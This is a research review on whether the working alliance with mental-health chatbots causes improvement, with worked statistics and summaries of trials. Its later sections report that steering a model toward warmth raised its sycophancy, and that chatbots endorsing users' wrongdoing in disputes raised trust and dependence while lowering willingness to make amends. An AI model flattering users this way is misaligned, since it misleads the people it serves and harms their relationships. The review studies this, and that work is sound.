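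Human support can change the bond without changing agreement on tasks. *Working alliance and adherence mediate the effect of guidance* compared people who used a web-based depression programme with and without personal guidance. Early in treatment, the guided group's bond scores were 0.71 standard deviations higher, but the two groups' task scores were nearly the same. Haaf and colleagues report that only task and goal agreement correlated with improvement in that study. Users might likewise grow fonder of a friendlier chatbot even if its exercises suited them no better.

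### Strong empathy and weak tailoring

Ratings of a chatbot's therapy sessions suggest that this is a real risk with generative chatbots. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (2026), Arthur Herbener of Aarhus University and colleagues gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one session of CBT with a chatbot. According to *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026), the students spent 30 minutes with the chatbot on problems such as perfectionism or fear of giving presentations. A second language model tracked the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot to move from getting acquainted to working out the problem, trying a technique and closing the session.

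Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which has a maximum of 66 points, with 40 considered adequate. The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human practitioners across 18 earlier studies. When the chatbot was compared with only the six most rigorous of those studies, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

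The individual skills varied much more than the averages suggest. Dolan reports that the chatbot did better than human practitioners at expressing empathy, validating feelings and creating a sense of collaboration, which are roughly the skills that earn a high bond score. It was worse at identifying a person's key beliefs, leading them to their own insights and adapting a technique to their situation, so it was unreliable at the skills that should make an exercise fit the person.

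The comparison with humans is indirect. The practitioners had treated other clients, often in recorded sessions where raters could hear their tone of voice. The raters in the new study also knew they were judging a chatbot, and a single session with mildly distressed students leaves little opportunity to adapt. Herbener cautions that skill in a session is not the same as clinical effectiveness. These limitations don't affect the finding that the chatbot's skill varied widely between students, because the same kind of raters scored every session on the same scale.

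Language models may also default to warmth. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026) examined three ways a CBT therapist might respond: validating the person's feelings, asking questions that help them examine a thought, or offering another perspective. DeepSeek-R1-8B, one of the four models, got 96% of CBT exam questions right, but in conversation it chose validation about 67% of the time and questioning about 7%, and human reviewers rated it the least effective. The other three models also favoured validation. Having the models draft a reply of each kind and pick the best shifted their behaviour by little more than 1% on the researchers' own measure.

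These were small models talking to simulated users, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the chatbots people use today. A purpose-built chatbot may also behave differently. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5.3 and Ash received the same opening message from someone who felt like a burden. GPT-5.3 offered a reassuring interpretation and proposed to work through the problem together, while Ash asked what made the person feel certain. This is only one exchange, but it illustrates the difference between comfort and technique.

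Users may not notice that difference. A student who has never had CBT wouldn't know that a therapist would have asked a question where the chatbot offered sympathy, and might rate both the bond and the exercises highly. Ash users' answers to the alliance items were more alike than CanRelax users' answers. If users of generative chatbots don't separate liking the chatbot from believing in its methods, separate scores for tasks and the bond will add little, and someone will have to read the conversations to check whether the technique fits.

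## Working out whether alliance or improvement comes first

A student might rate a chatbot warmly in week two and be much less depressed by week six. The alliance may have helped, or the student may have already felt better by week two and credited the chatbot, which would be reverse causation. The correlations for Ash (about 0.30) and CanRelax (0.18) are consistent with both explanations and several others.

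### Other ways to get a positive correlation

If hopeful people warm to any chatbot and also recover faster, hopefulness is a confounder, a third factor that makes alliance and outcome correlate even if neither affects the other.

Answering habits can have the same result. The same person fills in the alliance and symptom questionnaires, so someone who tends to choose the favourable end of every scale will report a strong alliance and few symptoms. The two questionnaires may also overlap in content, as some alliance items about tasks do with symptom scales. In *Therapeutic alliance, motivation for change, and mental distress*, a study of webcam-based treatment for internet use disorders, the researchers suspected that their alliance questionnaire, the HAQ, might reflect symptom improvement more than the alliance itself.

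Dropout could also create a correlation between alliance and improvement, but not necessarily a positive one. Imagine 100 users, half of whom like the chatbot and half of whom improve, with no connection between the two, so each of the four combinations has 25 people. Those who neither like it nor improve have the most reason to leave. If 15 of them do, the correlation among the remaining 85 is −0.21, because most of those who stayed without liking the chatbot had improved. The correlation would be +0.21 if the 15 came instead from another group, such as people who improved without liking the chatbot and no longer needed it. Both kinds of departure surely happen, and the net effect could go either way.

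Confounding can also hide a real link. This may have happened with Clare, whose most distressed users gave it the highest early ratings. The review *Therapeutic Alliance in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy in Child and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a similar pattern with human therapists, in which independent observers judged that young people with worse depression before treatment formed stronger alliances.

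### What early improvement could produce by itself

A small calculation shows how far reverse causation could go. Suppose that early improvement has a correlation of 0.4 with the alliance rating and 0.5 with the final outcome, and that alliance has no effect at all. Alliance and outcome will still correlate, because both go with early improvement:

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

This is slightly more than the whole CanRelax correlation. To remove the contribution of early improvement, researchers calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how alliance and outcome go together among people who had improved equally by the time they gave the rating:

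(0.20 − 0.4 × 0.5) ÷ √((1 − 0.4²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0

The next table applies the same formula to correlations from real studies. It keeps the invented values of 0.4 and 0.5, so the last column shows only what would be left of each correlation if those values were right.

| Treatment | Published *r* | *r* left after removing early improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ash, anxiety | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Ash, depression | 0.30 | 0.13 |
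| Face-to-face therapy | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| CanRelax | 0.18 | −0.03 |

The Ash correlations would remain but shrink to half their size or less, and the CanRelax correlation would disappear. Early improvement would explain the whole depression result for Ash only if it correlated more strongly with both alliance and outcome, for example at 0.55 with each.

For face-to-face therapy, the invented values are probably too high, since the correlation barely fell when Flückiger and colleagues adjusted for early progress. Whether it would fall as little for chatbots is uncertain, because none of the chatbot studies that relate alliance to symptoms reports this adjustment. Schläpfer and colleagues adjusted only for what CanRelax users reported at the start, and the Kai students apparently rated the chatbot too late for their ratings to predict any further improvement.

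The adjustment would matter most for Ash, because so much of the improvement came early. In the latest version of their paper, which follows 299 users for up to a year, Hull and colleagues estimate that PHQ-9 scores fell about 2.8 points more in the first two weeks than in the next two. Since the total fall by week six was 4.7 points, roughly 70% of it had probably happened by the time users first rated the alliance.

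Whatever linked alliance ratings to improvement seems to have happened early. At week two, the improving group's average rating was already 0.42 points higher than the non-responders', and by week six the gap had grown only to 0.50. This makes it less likely that a slowly deepening alliance drove later recovery. But we can't tell from these ratings whether the early alliance led to the early improvement, the improvement led to the alliance, or some users were inclined towards both from the start.

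### Measuring sooner and adjusting for earlier change

The simplest remedy is to measure the alliance before most of the change in symptoms has happened. *The Relationship Between Working Alliance and Symptom Improvement in Cognitive Therapy* did this with patients seeing human therapists for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Patients who rated the alliance one standard deviation higher after their first session finished treatment with symptoms 0.19 standard deviations lower, after adjustment for their initial severity. When therapists rated the alliance, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations.

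One session leaves little time for improvement to raise the alliance rating. Patients' answering habits can't explain why therapists' ratings predicted outcomes, though an experienced therapist may be able to tell who is likely to do well. Unlike in most online programmes, the bond also predicted outcomes, whether patients or therapists rated it.

In online treatment, as in face-to-face therapy, alliance ratings made late in treatment tend to be more closely linked to outcome than early ones. *The change of working alliance and the association to treatment outcome* (Kramuschke, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a meta-analysis of internet-based treatments in which the timing of the rating was the only feature that reliably changed its correlation with outcome. Ratings from the end of treatment correlated with outcome more often. The systematic review *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based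 Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* gives the example of patients who received both therapy sessions and a digital programme. Their alliance at six weeks did not predict outcome, but their alliance at 12 weeks did. Selfapy users who received calls showed the same pattern.

Users' first impressions of a chatbot may have little to do with the alliance that develops later. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, 1,284 new Ash users rated their agreement with it on goals soon after their first session and again at week four. The early rating explained only 15% of the variation in the later one (a correlation of about 0.39), whereas early satisfaction with personal relationships explained 37% of the variation in that satisfaction four weeks later. Some of the instability in goal agreement is probably measurement error, because a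 single question is a noisy measure. Even so, a rating from day one may be too early to capture the alliance, while waiting until week two may be too late to rule out reverse causation.

Researchers can instead measure alliance somewhat later and adjust for the change that came before. The depression review describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of an internet programme that patients used alongside their usual treatment. Patients rated the alliance after three weeks, and the symptoms of those who rated it higher fell more, even after the researchers controlled for early change. This is close to the test that Ash needs, but Meyer and colleagues measured alliance with a version of the HAQ, the questionnaire that may partly measure improvement.

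Adjusting for early improvement can also remove too little or too much. Symptom questionnaires measure early improvement with some error, so part of its influence remains in the correlation after adjustment. In the invented example, if a fifth of the variation in measured early improvement were random error, the partial correlation would be 0.05 instead of zero, even though alliance had no effect.

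If alliance works quickly, adjusting for improvement by day 14 would create the opposite mistake by removing part of the effect being studied. For example, a student who trusts the chatbot on day two might try its breathing exercise that night and be sleeping better by day ten. Publishing the correlation with and without the adjustment would at least let readers see how much the result depends on it.

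No questionnaire captures every relevant trait, so some confounders will remain. Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, tried to deal with this in a trial that randomly assigned 308 people in an acute first or second episode of psychosis to CBT, supportive counselling or routine care alone. They were concerned that people who form good alliances might do well without therapy.

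Goldsmith and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects the treatment people get but can't affect their outcome in any other way. Random assignment works well for this because hopeful people should be equally common in every group. Patients in routine care had no trial therapist to rate, but some of them would have formed a strong alliance with a therapist if they had been given one. If those patients recovered just as well without therapy, then the alliance didn't cause the recovery of similar patients who had therapy. The researchers concluded that therapy could help or harm patients, depending on the alliance.

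The Therabot and Kai trials both had waiting lists, so researchers could try the same approach with them. The estimates would be very imprecise unless baseline information predicted fairly well who would bond with a chatbot.

### Following the same people from week to week

Another way to deal with stable traits is to compare people with themselves. A hopeful student might always rate the alliance around 4.5 and have few symptoms, while a more sceptical one always rates it around 3 and has more. Across the two students, a stronger alliance accompanies fewer symptoms. It is more useful to look at how either student's symptoms change after a week in which the alliance was stronger than usual for that student.

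A random-intercept cross-lagged panel model does this for many people at once. It estimates each person's own average for alliance and for symptoms, then works only with the weekly departures from those averages:

symptoms this week = *p* × symptoms last week + *a* × alliance last week + chance

alliance this week = *q* × alliance last week + *b* × symptoms last week + chance

If a stronger alliance leads to fewer symptoms, *a* is negative, and if fewer symptoms lead to a stronger alliance, *b* is negative. Both can be negative at once. Suppose *a* is −1 and a user who normally rates the alliance 3.5 rates it 4.0 this week. All else being equal, their PHQ-9 score next week should be half a point lower than usual.

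Hopefulness and answering habits can't explain such a result if they stay the same from week to week, because they are already part of the person's average. Temporary events could still explain it. For example, a student whose exams have just finished may feel warmer towards the chatbot this week and less depressed next week. The method also doesn't measure any benefit from an alliance that is strong from the start and never changes, so a small *a* would not prove that alliance is useless.

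With human therapists, alliance and symptoms seem to influence each other. The study of internet use disorders cites a meta-analysis that confirmed this reciprocal link, especially early in therapy. But the review of therapy for young people describes research on depression in which the early alliance affected later symptoms but symptoms did not affect the later alliance.

The closest evidence to a chatbot study comes from a four-week smartphone meditation programme that people used without human guidance. *Evidence for Bidirectional, Cross-Lagged Associations Between Alliance and Psychological Distress* applied the model above to 302 users, 80% of whom had elevated depression or anxiety. Alliance predicted later distress, and distress predicted later alliance. This supports the idea that feeling allied with software can come before improvement better than any single correlation does. It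 also confirms that distress can affect alliance with software, so this effect probably accounts for at least part of a typical alliance–outcome correlation. But a meditation app doesn't hold a conversation, and users may form a different kind of alliance with software that does.

Measuring the alliance repeatedly doesn't show whether it changed before symptoms did unless symptoms are also measured repeatedly. Kramuschke and colleagues analysed data from 146 people who had lost a pregnancy and completed ten writing tasks, with emailed feedback from a therapist. The alliance grew between the fourth and tenth tasks, and people whose alliance grew more had a larger reduction in grief. However, the researchers measured grief only before and after treatment. Some of the reduction may have come before the fourth task, and even if it all came later, we couldn't tell whether the alliance or the grief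 changed first.

No one appears to have published a within-person analysis of this kind for a chatbot. It might not require a new study, because Hull and colleagues measured both alliance and symptoms at weeks two, four and six, and three time points are the minimum for this model. The main drawback is that most of the improvement had already happened by week two.

### Whether alliance works by keeping people using the chatbot

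If alliance helps only by increasing use, as the Kai researchers' model implies, it still matters, but a well-timed reminder might have the same effect.

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* provides evidence on the link between alliance and use. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public and 73 psychology students who had used chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, for mental health support.

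| Group | Average alliance (6 to 42) | Correlation with how often they used it | Correlation with length of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29.1 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Students | 26.4 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Members of the public with a stronger alliance came back more often but did not have longer conversations. This may be because a long conversation can be spent either on useful work or on going over the same worry. The students' results are less dependable because more than two-thirds of the students rarely used a chatbot for their mental health, none did so daily, and only one usually talked for over half an hour.

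The survey can't show whether alliance leads to use. Everyone answered all the questions at one point in time, and people may grow attached to a chatbot because they use it often. Some respondents used several chatbots, and the researchers did not tell them which one to rate. They also collected no clinical outcomes, so the survey provides no evidence on whether use leads to improvement.

In the study of 1,284 Ash users, the average participant used Ash on about 18 days over four weeks. People who used it on more days, had more sessions, spent more minutes or sent more messages reported a stronger alliance at week four, after adjustment for their first alliance rating. More days, sessions and minutes also predicted slightly better sleep, greater satisfaction with life and relationships, and more days out of the house. The number of messages did not reliably predict any of these outcomes.

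People who wrote more felt more allied with Ash but did not clearly function better. This contrast is small because even the reliable links were weak. Ten extra days of use were associated with a life satisfaction score 0.27 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Days of use correlated at about 0.15 with alliance and at most 0.11 with any measure of functioning.

Multiplying the two gives the largest effect that alliance could have through days of use on these figures, even if all of the first link ran from alliance to use:

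0.15 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02

Using the survey's 0.26 for the first link raises the estimated effect through engagement only to 0.03. The correlation of 0.30 between alliance and depression among Ash users is about ten times as large, so alliance seems unlikely to work mainly by bringing people back. This comparison is rough because one study measured everyday functioning and the other measured symptoms. The functioning study also included only people who were still answering questions at week four, and they used Ash more than typical users did. With Kai, the estimated effect through engagement was much larger, at 0.18, because use had a much stronger link with improvement.

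Heavier use can also be a sign that someone feels worse. Hull and colleagues' latest analysis combines days, minutes and words into one measure of engagement, and again links heavier use to less improvement among non-responders and more in the improving group. Clare users who texted more reported a weaker alliance, but the number and length of calls had little relation to alliance. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* concludes that closeness and amount of use are not interchangeable.

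Measuring alliance, use and symptoms at different times could also help show which comes first. Chatbots record every session automatically, so researchers can compare an alliance rating from week two with use in weeks three and four and symptoms in week six. In the Ash functioning study, by contrast, researchers counted use over the same four weeks in which people's lives were changing. Someone who started sleeping better in week one may have found it easier to keep opening the app.

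## Experiments that change how connected users feel

Statistical adjustments can only account for causes that someone has measured or that stay constant. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment that varies the chatbot's behavior at random. Suppose they randomly assign 100 students to a warm version of a chatbot and another 100 to a reserved version with the same exercises. Neither hopefulness nor early improvement can affect which version a student gets, so if the warm group ends up less depressed by more than chance would explain, the chatbot's manner caused the difference.

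This still wouldn't prove that feeling connected helped, because the warm version might also flatter students, write longer replies or question their thoughts less. If it lowered PHQ-9 scores by one point by strengthening the alliance, but raised them by one point by questioning students less, the trial would find no difference in depression even though the alliance had helped. If the warm version also explained the exercises better, researchers might credit the alliance with a benefit that came from the clearer explanations.

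Randomly assigning the chatbot's manner can therefore serve as an instrumental variable, as random assignment to therapy did for Goldsmith and colleagues, only if manner affects symptoms solely through how connected users feel. Few changes in manner are likely to meet this condition.

### Setting a model's manner

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment of this kind, run at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race. On weekdays for four weeks, participants talked for five to ten minutes with Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose language model that anyone can download and modify.

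The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of "relationship-seeking" behavior by the model. At the highest level, the model joked, expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and acted as though it cared about the user. At the lowest, it was cold and formal.

Developers usually set a chatbot's manner with a written instruction such as "be warm and friendly", but Kirk and colleagues changed the numbers inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers. The researchers used about 16,000 examples, each contrasting a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, to find a set of numbers called a steering vector. Adding this vector at one particular layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. The five levels were −1, −0.5,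 0, 0.5 and 1 times the vector, where the half values have a milder effect and 0 leaves the model's usual manner unchanged.

Users can't easily talk a steered model out of its manner, which is an advantage over written instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate study of 297 people, participants noticed the differences between steering levels and found the replies almost equally coherent.

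However, steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest. Those two settings were slightly more extreme than any in the main trial, but the trial still varied warmth and agreeableness together.

### Closer to the model but no healthier

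The main analysis compares people who talked to the two relationship-seeking versions with people who talked to the two relationship-avoiding ones. The ratings in the table run from 0 to 100, and the two health outcomes are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference with a relationship-seeking model | Reliably different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the model as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 points | yes |
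| Perceived understanding | +10.3 points | yes |
| Separation distress | +6.0 points | yes |
| Likeability | +5.4 points | yes |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points | yes |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 points | no |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) | no |
| Social health | 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) | no |

Perceived understanding combines three questions on whether users felt connected to the model, felt that it was aware of their thoughts and feelings, and felt understood by it. Separation distress measures how strongly users agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. The emotional health score mainly reflects depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the social health score reflects loneliness and contact with other people.

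The warmer models made people feel closer to them, and people felt slightly better right after talking to them. This improvement in mood shrank over the month, and neither emotional nor social health measurably improved.

We can estimate how large an effect this rules out. If ratings of perceived understanding had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, the warmer models raised them by 10.3 ÷ 25, or about 0.41 standard deviations. The next table shows how much emotional health should have improved if feeling understood affected it as strongly as earlier correlations between alliance and outcome suggest.

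| Earlier correlation, treated as an effect | Expected improvement in emotional health |
|---|---|
| Ash, total alliance and depression (0.30) | 0.12 SD |
| CanRelax, total alliance (0.18) | 0.07 SD |
| CanRelax, bond only (0.10) | 0.04 SD |

The upper end of the trial's interval is 0.05, so the first two effects look too large, but the third is still possible. Harm from sycophancy could have hidden a benefit of connection, but only if the two effects almost exactly cancelled out.

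The unchanged helpfulness ratings may be as informative as the health scores. In online programmes, agreement on tasks has generally predicted outcomes better than the bond has, and perceived helpfulness is the closest thing to task agreement that Kirk and colleagues measured. If people benefit from a chatbot mainly because its methods suit them, that would explain why making it friendlier without making it more useful didn't improve their health.

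These results apply only partly to treatment. The participants came from the general population, and people with few symptoms have little room to improve. They had conversations with the model but no course of therapy, so the trial could not detect any benefit that comes from doing exercises more willingly. The trial also used questions about attachment instead of the WAI-SR, so nobody rated agreement on goals or tasks. A stronger alliance with a treatment chatbot might still help people with depression.

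Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy. Those who discussed personal matters relied on the model 8.6 points more on a 100-point scale, but their emotional health at the end was 0.06 standard deviations worse than the policy group's. Compared with a separate sample of 1,506 people who had only one AI conversation that month, the personal group did no worse and the policy group did slightly better. Personal conversations may therefore have taken up time that people could have spent on something better for them, though the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two samples.

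### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to repeat it. The two usually go together, but someone may keep reaching for their phone in the evening long after they have stopped enjoying what they find on it.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every conversation by asking how likeable and engaging the model was. They measured wanting once a week by asking about separation distress. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired slightly of the relationship-seeking models and came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more.

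Separation distress rose in every group, by about 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with warmer models. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. It may reflect sadness at the end of a pleasant, paid daily routine rather than dependence. But people also came to feel less understood by the model over the same month, which doesn't normally happen as a friendship deepens.

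The researchers also measured attachment through behavior. At the end, they told participants that the model's servers would shut down and let them say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for the time this took, but 44% said goodbye. Participants' odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to a model only once, which suggests that politeness was not the only reason. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm model, but they did not differ reliably between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups overall.

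Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| rose | rose | 45.2% |
| fell | fell | 18.1% |
| rose | fell | 13.8% |
| fell | rose | 23.0% |

The researchers describe the last row as a sign that dependency is forming. The 23.0% covers everyone in the trial, including those who talked to the cold versions, so it is not the share of people who become dependent on a warm chatbot. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows the pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. That is a difference of about 4 percentage points, so the shares were probably around 25% and 21%. Combining a warm model with personal topics had a larger effect, with one extra person in every 11 showing the pattern compared with a cold model and policy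 topics.

The sorting also uses only the direction of each change, not its size. A participant who enjoyed the conversations slightly less each week and was slightly sadder when they ended would count as showing the dependency pattern. The sorting is better evidence that liking and wanting a chatbot can move in opposite directions than of how many people have a problem.

Enjoyment, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at the moderate warmth setting of 0.5 and fell at the strongest, perhaps because people found the model's emotional displays and claims of lived experience off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a natural setting of 0.28, already fairly close to the peak. A developer who makes a chatbot as affectionate as possible to improve alliance scores may lower them instead.

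### Voice, text and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 300 each.

In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use did not differ significantly between conditions, even though the conversations themselves did.

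A lack of significant effects doesn't rule out small ones. If the three groups for text and voice were equally large, each had about 327 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations:

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 327) ≈ 0.22

Adjusting for participants' starting scores would improve on this, but the trial could still have missed the effect expected from a modest increase in alliance.

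People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes in every condition. Because the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, the experiment is no better than a survey at showing whether heavy use makes people lonelier.

Participants who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. Because trust is part of the bond, a high bond score may not be a good sign. But dependence may also have led people to trust the chatbot more.

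Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it couldn't test whether using one was better than using none. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) made that comparison in a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either texting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

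People who thought of Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their social lives. The score measured only how far their answers were from neutral, so people who called the effect moderately helpful got the same score as those who called it moderately harmful. The researchers propose that wanting company leads people to see Replika as more human, which then leads them to feel a greater social impact. The evidence for this is correlational, because people decided for themselves how human Replika seemed.

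### AI and human feedback in Stockholm

In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. Five groups took a nine-week online CBT course, and the sixth was put on a waiting list.

In four of the groups, people received written feedback on their homework about once a week. Thirteen therapists wrote it for two of these groups. For the other two, a language model wrote it and a psychologist checked it but never changed a message. In each pair, the researchers told one group the truth about who wrote the feedback and told the other the opposite. The fifth group took the course without feedback. No participants had live conversations with a chatbot.

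Before the trial, 74% of the people screened found the treatment more credible when they imagined a human writing the feedback. But social anxiety fell substantially with both AI and human feedback. On a scale from 0 to 68, where everyone started at about 40, people who completed the final questionnaire improved by an average of 11.6 points with AI and 14.2 with a human.

In the main analysis, which also uses the weekly scores of people who left early, the final difference was 1.15 points in favour of human feedback, with an interval from 3.62 points in favour of AI to 5.91 in favour of humans. The researchers had decided to count AI feedback as good enough only if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points, and they couldn't. "Almost as much improvement" fairly describes the estimate, but the trial did not establish that AI feedback works as well as human feedback.

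Participants who received feedback also rated the alliance every week on the Session Alliance Inventory, a six-item questionnaire based on the WAI. Ratings rose during the course, with no detectable difference by who actually wrote the feedback or who participants thought wrote it. People who thought an AI was writing rated the alliance 0.65 points lower on average (interval −2.86 to 1.57), presumably on a scale from 0 to 30. The paper's tables give differences between groups instead of each group's average, so readers can't compare these ratings with those for Woebot or Therabot.

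Some participants felt a bond with whoever they thought was writing. In Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), Carlbring recalls that people who had received AI feedback wrote back that no one had ever understood them so well.

Participants may not have believed what the researchers told them about the author. At the end, they rated the author from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). The average was 47 when the researchers had said the author was human and 27 when they had said it was an AI. Even when the researchers had truthfully said the author was human, the average was only 58. Few participants held either belief with any confidence, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of those beliefs.

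A bigger problem is that the feedback may have had little effect, whether AI or a human wrote it. People who took the course without feedback finished with an average anxiety score of 24.4, compared with 26.2 for those who received it. The interval for the adjusted difference is wide, from −4.7 to 6.6, so feedback may still have had a moderate effect. But if it had none, AI and human feedback would look equally good because neither was helping.

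The trial also fell short of its target of 480 participants, which is listed in ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026). The researchers registered the trial there months after recruitment began. Only 96 of the 176 people who received feedback completed the final anxiety questionnaire. Carlbring has received fees from OpenAI, whose models wrote the AI feedback, but the company did not fund the trial.

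Hlynsson and colleagues also examined whether alliance preceded or followed improvement in 86 people who had received feedback from either source. They divided the course into three phases. People whose alliance was one standard deviation stronger in one phase had anxiety scores about 0.07 standard deviations lower in the next, after adjustment for their earlier anxiety. Anxiety did not reliably predict later alliance.

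This is the order we would expect if alliance helps, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tried to fit a model that compares each person with themselves over time, but their sample was too small, so stable traits such as hopefulness could explain the result. They also say the result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran. Random assignment does not strengthen the finding, because it did not produce groups with different levels of alliance.

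### Changing the alliance within treatment

A trial testing whether alliance causes improvement would need to deliver a treatment, randomly vary the alliance and measure symptoms afterwards. The table compares the trials that randomly varied some feature of the AI or its feedback. "No" in the last two columns means no detectable difference.

| Trial | What the researchers varied | Treatment? | Did connection differ? | Did health differ? |
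|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | warmth of manner | no | yes | no |
| Fang and colleagues | text or voice, and topic | no | no (dependence) | no (loneliness) |
| Hlynsson and colleagues | real and supposed author of feedback | yes | no | no |
| *Anna vs. Judith* | type of therapy | yes | no | no |

*Anna vs. Judith* compared a CBT chatbot and a waiting list with a chatbot offering psychodynamic therapy, which explores hidden feelings and recurring patterns in relationships. Both chatbots earned high alliance ratings, but after four weeks neither had reduced social anxiety significantly more than the waiting list, partly because people on the list improved too. A month later, only the psychodynamic chatbot had a significant advantage over the waiting list. With 102 people divided into three groups, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

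Designers may also find it hard to deliberately change how connected users feel. Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Matters*, randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to use one of three versions of a chatbot for eight days. The first led users through the stages of a self-help therapy, the second had the same material but didn't enforce the stages, and the third was GPT-4o with no therapy material.

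Users rated the staged version as more natural, at 3.96 out of 5 compared with 3.04 and 3.21 for the others. Ratings of trust and empathy did not differ reliably between versions. The plain version had the highest average empathy rating, 3.90, although it used no therapeutic method. With about 22 people in each group, only very large differences were likely to show up. The researchers did not measure clinical outcomes.

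*Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025) describes a chatbot designed to increase both empathy and alliance. Its developers asked users who gave it the lowest warmth rating what had made it seem uncaring, and users who gave it the highest rating what it had done to make them feel cared for. A later trial could add or remove the features these users described while keeping the exercises the same.

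Such a trial would have to be much larger than the Stockholm comparison, which had 88 people per group. Suppose a warmer version raises alliance by half a standard deviation, and the true effect of alliance on symptoms is as strong as the correlation for either Ash (0.30) or CanRelax (0.18). Symptoms would differ between the two versions by only 0.15 or 0.09 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 700 people per group if the effect matched Ash's correlation and 1,900 if it matched CanRelax's. Adjusting for initial symptoms would reduce those numbers by about a quarter if initial and final scores correlated at 0.5.

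## Feeling close without getting better

In the Oxford trial, warmer models made people feel closer to them but no healthier. These models were also more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. Other experiments, which vary agreement separately from warmth, show one way a chatbot can feel supportive without doing much good. Closeness can also turn into dependence, or a person may want company from the chatbot rather than treatment.

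### Agreeable replies

Suppose a student tells a chatbot about a row with a flatmate that was mostly the student's fault. A reply that takes the student's side will feel supportive, and the student may give the chatbot a high bond score. But if the reply makes the student less likely to apologise, the student could lose a friend.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) studied disputes like this one in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They began with 2,000 Reddit posts in which the writer asked whether they were in the wrong and other Reddit users judged that they were. On average, 11 language models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

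The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people imagined being in a dispute and read one reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The table shows how the endorsing chatbot changed people's ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

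| Rating after the conversation | Difference with an endorsing chatbot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Wish to use it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

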